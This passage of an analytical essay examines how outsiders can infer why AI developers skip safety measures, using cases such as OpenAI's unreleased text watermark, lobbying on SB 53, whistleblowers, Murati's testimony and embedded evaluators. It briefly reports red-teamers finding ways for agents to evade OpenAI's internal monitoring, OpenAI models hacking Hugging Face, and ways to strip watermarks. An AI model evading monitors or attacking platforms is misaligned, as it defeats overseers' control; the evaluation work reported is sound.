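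A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and said that the model's improved core had first appeared in that update (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in February* says Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than double the reasoning performance of its predecessor. It scored 77.1% on the same puzzles, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the model and not from Deep Think's extra computation.

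Google's first answer may still have been literally true. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, and Google says that Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Whether an upgrade counts as a new model is partly a matter of naming, but the promise in the framework depends on performance, which had risen sharply.

The results Google eventually published were reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think, in which the model reached none of the framework's critical levels. It did pass an early-warning threshold in cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had. The report does not give the dates of the tests, which took place in February or earlier. If they took longer than a week, Google had begun them before it released Deep Think and was late only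 in publishing, which would fit its second answer. If they took less, Google may have released Deep Think before fully testing it.

A lack of capacity explains little here, since Google had given an earlier Deep Think its own report in August 2025 (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025)) and needed only seven more days this time. Google probably did not doubt the value of the tests either, since it ran them. Poor coordination between teams remains possible. A commercial motive is also possible, because a report published on 12 February might have revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro before its launch. Google could have avoided that problem by holding Deep Think back for a week, so a commercial motive would mean that it gave up prompt disclosure to avoid a fairly short delay.

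Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that Google said the tests were complete and the report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published it. OpenAI had also been weeks late that year with a report for its Deep Research product. Repeated lateness makes a one-off mistake a less likely explanation and suggests that developers give these documents low priority, whether because of competition or because nobody has the job of finishing them on time. In April 2026 Google revised its framework, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the revision, found it clearer about when the company reassesses new versions of a model.

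### Public support for rules and private lobbying

A company that says it would adopt a measure if its rivals did can show it is sincere by supporting a law that requires all of them to adopt it. In the earlier model, Firm 1 should support such a law because it would benefit overall, while Firm 2 should oppose it because the measure would still be too expensive. Lobbying can therefore help distinguish companies that fear competitors from those deterred by the direct cost, which a single omission seldom does.

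Real lobbying is harder to interpret. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to go further than the law already did. One expert suggested that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, when the company had reason to want to look responsible. A firm that saw no safety benefit might still support a rule that burdened its rivals more than itself. Support is better evidence of concern about safety when the rule would require the company to do something burdensome that it does not already do.

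Opposition to a law can have several motives too. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That worry is reasonable if a law protects staff who speak to the press, but much less so if it protects only reports to the authorities, who can keep them confidential. A company that cared only about secrets should offer to accept the narrower law, while one that feared embarrassment or investigation would oppose that law as well.

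The exact amendments a company asks for are therefore more informative than its overall position. In California, the Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed a draft of SB 53 "unless amended", according to the State Assembly. Because a trade group represents many companies, its position cannot show what any one of them would accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including its whistleblower protections, so it did not object to all protections of this kind.

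A company's conduct after a law passes also tests its support for the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher criticises this document for defining levels of risk without setting binding safeguards for them, while the more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law did not cover. OpenAI also wrote a separate compliance document, but Google did not, so a developer could comply without one. Anthropic's decision to separate the two documents suggests that it wanted to limit its legal exposure. Fear of competitors could also have been a motive, because SB 53 lets each company write its own rules, and a strict document would have bound only Anthropic.

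### Research and computing power

Spending is harder to fake than a statement, but outsiders rarely see a developer's safety budget and have to use published research as a rough substitute. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 18% of the papers from five leading companies (383 of 2,157) and 13% of those from six American universities (795 of 6,104).

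The companies look more committed than the universities by this measure, but making a model reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the number of papers does not measure their cost. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid research that could damage their products. But the share was only 6% at universities, which do not sell the products. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics lack access to data on how people use AI systems, so the gap can have different causes in companies and universities.

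Computing power is easier to compare with a promise because a company can count it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team would work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 its two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

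The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20. If OpenAI's total later grew to 500 units, those 20 would be only 4% of it, so the company could keep its promise while the team's share fell.

Inability is a weak excuse for a shortfall of this kind, because OpenAI had the chips and its managers decided who could use them. They may have preferred to use the chips for products because of competition, or lost faith in the team's research. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing power later, since less than one of the four years had passed. The company has not published how much the team asked for or received, so the best evidence would come from internal records or from staff who saw the requests and replies.

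## Leaked documents, whistleblowers and sworn testimony

Staff can know things that outsiders could never work out from a company's conduct, such as who argued against a safety measure and what the others replied. But employees also have salaries, shares and grievances that may bias their accounts, and few of them speak publicly. It helps to judge an inside source by what she could have seen, what she would lose if she were wrong, and what she gains if people believe her.

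### Ranking the sources

The table ranks five kinds of source by how much they usually reveal about why a company left a measure out.

| Source | What it can show | What the source risks | What the source may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document from the time of the decision | What the people deciding knew and argued | Correction by colleagues who know the facts | Victory in an internal argument, or a clean record |
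| Sworn testimony | What the witness saw and heard | Prosecution for perjury | Revenge, or an advantage for a new employer |
| Named former employee | Events up to the day she left | Reputation, a lawsuit, sometimes shares | Attention, or work with the company's critics |
| Anonymous employee | Current events | Her job, if the company identifies her | Influence over a dispute at work |
| Outside assessor with inside access | Which measures exist and how well they work | Professional reputation | Continued access |

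Documents come first because people wrote them before anyone had to defend the decision in public. A memo can still mislead. Its author may have exaggerated a cost to win an argument with another team, and executives who expect a lawsuit choose their words carefully. When witnesses testify, the other side's lawyers can ask follow-up questions, but the testimony often comes years after the events.

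An anonymous employee may know more about what is happening inside an AI developer now than anyone who has left. However, readers can't check her position or motives, and she risks little by telling a false story as long as nobody identifies her. A careful newspaper reduces this problem by confirming who she is and finding a second source.

Outside assessors rank last here because companies usually let them in to examine safeguards, and they may never learn why one is missing. They would rank first if the question were whether a safeguard exists. Employees often don't know why a safeguard is missing either. A researcher knows that managers refused her request for computing power, but unless she was present when they decided, she is guessing at their reason. Her statement that her team was short of computing power is stronger evidence than her statement that greed was to blame.

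### Who leaves, who talks and what leaks

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to a post it cites from the forum LessWrong, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

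The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former staff from it. But the threat of losing equity can keep people from speaking even if the company never carries it out.

Suppose that 100 people leave a company, 40 of them think it neglects safety, and half of those 40 would normally say so in public. If an exit agreement silences nine in ten of these critics, outsiders hear from two people instead of 20. They would also hear from two if the company had no such agreement, only four of the 100 were worried, and half of those four spoke. The number of public critics is therefore weak evidence of opinion inside a company unless outsiders know what people risk by speaking. The near-silence of OpenAI's former staff before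 May 2024 was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

The few who speak out even though they could lose a lot of money are probably sincere, because it would be strange to risk $2 million for a story one did not believe, but they may still be wrong about the company's motives. People who leave over safety also tend to be those who already thought the danger was greatest, while colleagues who were content have little reason to contact a journalist.

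Insiders still face other deterrents to speaking out. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders said in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and email, to find out who could have seen leaked information. In October, OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", while the researchers warned that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Both sides could be right, because even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues.

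AIWI has also published a collection of 22 whistleblower cases, six named and sixteen anonymous. The named cases include Kokotajlo's and Timnit Gebru's. Google pushed Gebru out in a dispute over her research on the risks of language models. Other named cases, such as Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, have little to do with frontier AI. The consequences for the whistleblowers varied widely. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. Three of the six named whistleblowers founded organisations that now work on AI accountability.

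AIWI selected the 22 cases from more than 70 it had identified. It invited the whistleblowers to review the accounts but did not contact the companies. It reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company. This does not show how often speaking up works, because complaints that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known. In four of the six, the whistleblower complained internally before going outside the company.

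Journalists reported the sixteen anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. A company with more departures, or more reporters covering it, will produce more leaks, so these counts don't necessarily mean that the two companies are the worst.

One of the OpenAI cases directly concerns non-adoption. In April 2025, insiders said that the company had cut safety tests of its most important models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. If several people with direct knowledge agreed on this, it is good evidence that OpenAI tested less. It does not show why, because fear of competitors, the expense of testing and confidence in the models would all lead to shorter tests.

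### Comparing private and public documents

The best-known attempt to compare what a company knew with what it told the public concerns ExxonMobil and climate change. In 2015, journalists reported from old internal documents that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming decades earlier. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of picking out convenient passages and invited the public to read the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, read them for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017).

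"Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)" examined 187 documents, including 32 internal company documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers and 36 New York Times "advertorials", which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. It recorded whether each document accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. After allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time, it found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted this. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

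The comparison works because it applies the same question to every document and sorts the answers by audience. It can rule out one innocent explanation for a company's conduct. If a company's own scientists accept a danger that its advertisements deny, the denial probably does not reflect an honest belief that the danger is small. The gap alone doesn't show whether managers wanted to protect sales, avoid regulation or please investors.

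ExxonMobil commissioned a review from Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of document analysis, who judged the study unreliable. She objected that Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents themselves, knowing what they expected to find, and had combined the records of Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Most of the early advertorials were Mobil's and most of the internal documents were Exxon's, so the study might have found a disagreement between two companies instead of one company contradicting itself. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil executive, made similar criticisms in the journal that had published the study.

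The point about the merger was good, and Supran and Oreskes answered it in 2020 with further documents. These showed that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research before the merger and that Exxon had also spread doubt in public. The complaint about who classified the documents is still reasonable, but a few doubtful classifications can't explain the difference between 80% and 12%.

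A similar study of an AI developer should separate documents by subsidiary and date, and the people classifying them should not know which were private. The larger difficulty is that outsiders have decades of records from ExxonMobil but only scattered leaks from AI companies. With so few documents, what leakers choose to share matters more. A leaker who wants to embarrass a company will pass on the memo about lost customers and leave out the one about technical flaws.

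### OpenAI's text watermark

A leak in August 2024 allowed a small comparison of this kind. The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but was not using it. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and the watermark had been ready for about a year. A source told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to an excerpt republished by the news service OODA Loop.

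OpenAI's project grew out of work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the design that Aaronson's approach inspired. A language model normally writes by choosing each word at random from a few likely candidates. To add a watermark, the developer replaces the random numbers used for these choices with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match those numbers more often than they would by chance. The check works poorly on short passages, which contain few choices, and on facts or computer code, where often only one word is right.

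According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when there was enough text. The documents also contained two surveys from April 2023, quoted in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024). People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. However, 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

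In early June 2024, OpenAI staff discussed the watermark again and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one the company risked its "credibility as responsible actors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024).

OpenAI gave its public reasons on 4 August 2024, after the Journal's report, in an update to an existing post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate, and effective even against paraphrasing, but "trivial" to defeat by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI also cited the stigma for non-native English speakers, the many mistakes that even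 a low rate of false alarms would produce across a large volume of text, and its decision to give priority to marking images and sound, where it saw greater risks.

The public and private accounts agree about the watermark's accuracy and the danger of false accusations. They differ mainly in that the public post leaves out losing users, which staff had measured and discussed. According to the Journal, staff had "wavered" between transparency and the wish to attract and keep users. OpenAI's statement therefore looks true but selective, though nothing in the leak shows that the company's worries about evasion or unfairness were insincere.

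Evasion is a weaker reason than OpenAI's worry about false alarms. A student determined to cheat can translate an essay into another language and back, but many people won't bother, and an analysis by Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that a realistic aim is to identify most AI-generated content by making evasion harder. As for false alarms, suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100, with a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 95 AI essays and 9 honest ones, so 9 of the 104 accusations will be false.

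Google faced the same technical problems but decided differently. It published its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. According to Anthropic's article, Google had earlier served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Google has since built SynthID into Gemini's regular service and released code for others to use (InfoQ, 2026).

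Google's example shows that a large developer could apply such a watermark despite its flaws, which makes doubt about the watermark a somewhat weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision. But Google may have had less to lose. ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot and popular with students, while Google had other large businesses and stood to gain if its search engine could recognise AI text. A watermark also drives few users away if nobody can check for it, so the commercial risk to OpenAI came mainly from teachers having a detector.

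### What the law requires and what OpenAI does now

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has made marking compulsory in Europe for text as well as images, sound and video. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July require marks that make the origin of AI output detectable and verifiable, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Models already on the market get a transition period. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to whyaiman's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*. China's national standard also covers text, but California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires marks only in images, video and sound.

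Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watermarked text when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of Google's watermarking method. On 5 October, OpenAI wrote in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

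OpenAI's watermark, called textGrain, applies by default only in the EU, where it was due to reach eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can use it anywhere, but they have to turn it on. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 95% at 400, with a target of 1% false alarms. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%, and detection was also substantially worse for mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

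These figures make OpenAI's old doubts look more reasonable than the leaked 99.9% did. They come from the company while it was explaining why it would not go further, and textGrain may differ from the earlier watermark. But the leaked figure applied only when there was enough text, and is little evidence of how well the watermark worked on short or edited passages. A reader who knew only the Journal's figure would have overestimated how useful the watermark was to a teacher.

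OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing missed watermarks and false alarms, but anyone can use its public tool to check an image or sound file. The difference may reflect how easily people can edit text, as OpenAI argues. Restricting the text detector also gives a student in Paris little reason to switch from ChatGPT, because a teacher can't use it.

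A company threatened with a fine will usually comply whatever its earlier objection was, so the European rollout reveals little about why OpenAI held the watermark back in 2024. It is more informative that OpenAI leaves the watermark off by default where no law requires it, even though the technology works and costs little to turn on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, but only because it has no lasting way to limit it by region, so its wider coverage is not evidence of greater enthusiasm.

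### Which explanation fits the watermark best

Several of the seven explanations do not fit. OpenAI had the skill, since it had finished a watermark, and it debated the watermark for two years, so this was not an oversight. Running costs were small. OpenAI did not object in principle to marking AI output, because it marked images. It considered text less risky than images and sound and may therefore have seen less benefit in marking it, but this alone does not explain why it left a finished watermark unused.

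A watermark would make ChatGPT less useful to people who want AI text that nobody can recognise as such, even if every rival had one too. OpenAI's survey could not separate this loss of use from the loss of users to competitors, because the reported question was about a rival without a watermark. To separate the two, OpenAI would also have had to ask what users would do if all chatbots had watermarks.

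The table compares four explanations for OpenAI's decision in 2024 not to release the watermark. "Rivals" means that OpenAI would have released it if its competitors had done the same. "Lost demand" means that even then, OpenAI would have expected to lose too much use. "Doubt" covers both evasion and unfairness. The last column is for overdetermination. The percentages are rough estimates of how probable each finding would be if the explanation were true.

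| Finding | Rivals | Lost demand | Doubt | Rivals and doubt, each enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asked users about a rival without a watermark | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| In June 2024 staff sought alternatives and a plan for opinion and legislation | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| In public OpenAI cited evasion and unfairness, and not lost users | 60% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| In October 2026 OpenAI left the watermark off by default outside the EU | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
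| **Result from equal starting odds** | 18% | 12% | 22% | 48% |
| **Result if Google's example halves the starting odds of the two columns with doubt** | 28% | 18% | 17% | 37% |

The last finding is evidence against rivals being the only obstacle. By October 2026 Google was watermarking Gemini's text and Anthropic had announced a worldwide watermark, so a company that had feared only its competitors had less reason not to watermark. This is debatable, because other rivals may not mark text outside Europe, and OpenAI could also hope to attract users who dislike Google's and Anthropic's watermarks. If the finding were as probable under "rivals" as under the other explanations, at 60%, the probability of "rivals" in the first result would rise from 18% to 30%.

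The first and last columns add up to the probability that competition alone would have been enough to stop the watermark, which is about 65% in both results. The probability that competition was the decisive cause is only 18% or 28%. The leak supports the common view that OpenAI held the watermark back partly to keep its users. It gives much less support to the claim that OpenAI would have released the watermark if everyone else had released one.

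The survey also calls for some caution, because people often keep using a product as before after saying they would use it less, and a subscriber who uses ChatGPT less still pays the same fee. For identifying the cause, though, it matters more whether OpenAI's managers believed the figure. The survey is the clearest available sign of how large they thought the competitive loss, L in the earlier model, might be. The people who made the documents public chose what to show, so relevant evidence may be missing. An internal study of evasion, if OpenAI wrote one in 2023, would make doubt a more likely cause.

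### Mira Murati's testimony

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that nobody chose to leak. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the organisation's nonprofit mission. In May 2026 the court in Oakland watched a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the deployment safety board, an internal body that checks models before release.

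A lawyer asked Mira Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered that he had not (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that she did not always find Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, and thought he had undermined her and set executives against one another (*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

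Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her, but not necessarily what the lawyers had told him. The words "as you understand it" in the question reflect that limit. A misunderstanding between Altman and a lawyer could have produced the same false statement, so her testimony is stronger evidence that the statement was false than that Altman knew it was false.

According to TokenFeed, an online news site, Murati then contacted Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel at the time, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. If so, the company applied the safety measure despite an attempt to skip it. Altman might have wanted to skip the review because he was in a hurry to release the model before a rival's, or because he thought the model was too similar to an earlier one to need it.

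According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of Musk's claims, but it does not rebut Murati's testimony, since she did not bring the case. She also testified that Musk had been "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, which makes it less likely that she was simply helping his side.

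Murati's interests were mixed. She runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that could benefit from damage to Altman's reputation. But she had worked to bring him back after the board dismissed him in November 2023, and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. Helen Toner, a member of that board, testified that Murati had been waiting to see how things would turn out, without realising that she would decide the outcome.

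Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story of the dismissal. This is a reason for caution about her account of who did what during the crisis. It matters less for the exchange about the safety board, which involves a specific statement that Kwon could have contradicted. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and another former board member, Tasha McCauley, also gave evidence about why they dismissed Altman. Their complaints about his honesty don't independently confirm Murati's account of the exchange unless they learned of it from someone other than her.

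The trial did not settle whether Altman misled Murati, because the verdict was about a deadline. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. The evidence is still Murati's sworn account of one conversation, which is good evidence that Altman gave her a false assurance but poor evidence of his motive.

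### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on leaks and lawsuits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

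OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR had already shown how much a reviewer with access can add to a company's public account. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In a review published in October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the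 company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

As in the ExxonMobil comparison, METR could compare private and public evidence on the same question, but the gap between them was much smaller. METR did not find that Anthropic's staff privately believed the opposite of what the company published. A company can also have good reason to withhold examples of how its monitoring fails, because those examples could help someone evade the monitoring.

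Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They also learned that, when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from a system card. But the finding does not show why the monitoring was missing. Lack of staff, direct cost or a belief that such runs were harmless could each explain it.

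Unlike bank examiners, whom a bank can't send away, outside assessors of AI companies depend on access that the companies grant voluntarily and could decline to renew. An assessor who wants to keep that access has some reason to soften a report, although METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic suggests that this pressure has not been overwhelming.

Assessors could learn much more about why a developer did not adopt a safety measure if their agreement with the developer let them read the records of decisions and question the decision-makers. Someone present when managers cancel a test can write down the reasons they give each other that day, before a journalist asks and the press office prepares an answer.

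## Surveys and interviews of employees

A survey can reach hundreds of employees who would never contact a journalist, so it can show whether one insider's complaint is common. But colleagues who heard the same explanation at a staff meeting will tend to repeat it, so hundreds of matching answers about why a company skipped a test may all come from one executive.

### What employees can report

Employees are a good source on their own working conditions. A tester knows how many days she requested for testing and how many she got, whether her team filled its vacancies, and what happened after she raised a concern. If most testers at a company say they had time to spare, a lack of staff probably doesn't explain why the company didn't run a test.

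Employees are much worse witnesses to why leaders made a decision. Most of them see only the result and have to guess the reason, and people often misjudge even their own motives. They may also be wrong about who decided. In earlier studies, engineers and ethics specialists said that product managers, who oversee what a product does and when it ships, had the power to act on ethical concerns. But in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), product managers said that such decisions belonged to higher management. An engineer who blames a rushed launch on a product manager's ambition may therefore be wrong about both who decided and why.

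### Half a decade of research in industry

Most research on these questions concerns "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers reporting original evidence from people working in industry. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants each. Only two papers reported controlled experiments.

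The table lists the most common obstacles and the explanations that each could support.

| Obstacle | Papers | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the work low priority | More than 120 | Competition, direct cost, belief that the risk is low |
| Staff lack knowledge or training | More than 120 | Lack of skill |
| Tools and guidelines are too general for the product | More than 100 | Doubt that the measure works |

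Low priority is the hardest of these to interpret, because it comes close to restating that the company did not do the work. Practitioners often had to fit their checks into deadlines set by product teams, and leaders often resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. These details point to direct cost or competition more than to lack of skill, but they do not distinguish cost from competition.

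If at least 121 of the 161 papers report each of the first two obstacles, at least 81 must report both. Overdetermination may therefore be common, although a single paper can describe different obstacles at different companies. Because the counts are of papers, they don't show what share of employees face each obstacle.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were looking for. Their starting set may have favoured researchers they knew, though the database searches should have reduced this bias. A bigger limitation for this report is that most of the studies concern older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They also want more research on executives and legal staff, who are more likely to know why a company rejected a measure.

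### The study of product managers

Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 American product managers and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to be users of generative AI at work, but using a chatbot was enough. About half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers. Only a fifth worked in information technology, and others worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, so most of them do not work at frontier developers. Google funded the study.

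Respondents said which of eight practices they had adopted. The most common was protecting private data (47%), and the least common was adversarial testing (14%), in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents also said whether their workplace had committed leaders, principles for responsible AI, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives. Smith and colleagues then used a logistic regression for each practice to estimate how the odds of adopting it differed between respondents with and without each of these workplace conditions, after allowing for industry and company size.

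Leadership commitment was associated with odds 1.94 to 4.42 times as high for all eight practices. Principles and policies were also associated with all eight, but clear incentives with only six. The exceptions were protecting private data and making data or models more transparent, which one person can often do with few resources. Smith and colleagues conclude that more demanding practices, such as audits, need support from the organisation.

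The difference between the practices is less clear than this suggests. For both exceptions, the odds were 1.55 times as high with incentives, which could be due to chance in a survey of this size. But for the weakest of the other six associations, the odds were only 1.87 times as high. A larger survey might have found that incentives were associated with every practice.

The study's most striking result is that having a policy on generative AI multiplied the odds of adversarial testing by 14.44. Smith and colleagues describe this as making testing up to fourteen times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, this ratio would imply that 43% of people with one did, about nine times the share.

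None of these associations shows that committed leaders cause their staff to do more. The same people reported on their leaders and on their own practices, and someone who takes part in audits may infer that their leaders care. A demanding customer could also produce both the commitment and the audits. Even if leadership caused the difference, an investigator would still need to find out why some leaders were less committed. Those leaders might fear competitors or see little danger.

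The survey's answers about obstacles are also somewhat unreliable, because 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use looks like, while 27% said they faced none of the listed challenges. These add up to 104%, so at least 4% contradicted themselves. The University of Manchester reports from its own research that AI engineers know the risks but workplace culture prevents them from acting. Its researchers plan a larger survey.

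### Evidence from frontier developers

AIWI is running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core questions take five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. The questions cover what staff know about possible concerns, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for reporting them. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey. AIWI had not published any results by early December 2026, but it has promised a report.

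It is hard to verify that respondents are real employees, because they don't have to name their employer. AIWI recruits through channels that give it some assurance of who is answering, asks simple questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. A recent former employee could probably still pass these checks. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could deter a cautious employee from responding.

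Employees may have other reasons to hesitate. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026), includes an account from Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers whose dismissal OpenAI defended in October. He says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch founded AIWI and is hardly neutral, but employees who believe Balesni's account may be reluctant to answer an outside organisation's questions.

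The results should show whether staff feel able to raise concerns. They will probably show less about why leaders leave safety measures out, since none of AIWI's announced topics covers this.

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department after interviewing more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one employee described what the report called a "lax approach to safety", caused by a desire not to slow work on more powerful systems. Another thought their lab was poorly prepared to contain such a system.

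These interviews are mainly of historical interest because they took place before most developers had safety frameworks and before SB 53. The report does not identify which company each employee worked for, and the figure of 200 includes both outside experts and staff. A desire not to slow down could also come from fear of rivals, hope of profit or enthusiasm for the technology.

More recently, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so neither set of interviews shows how common such fears are.

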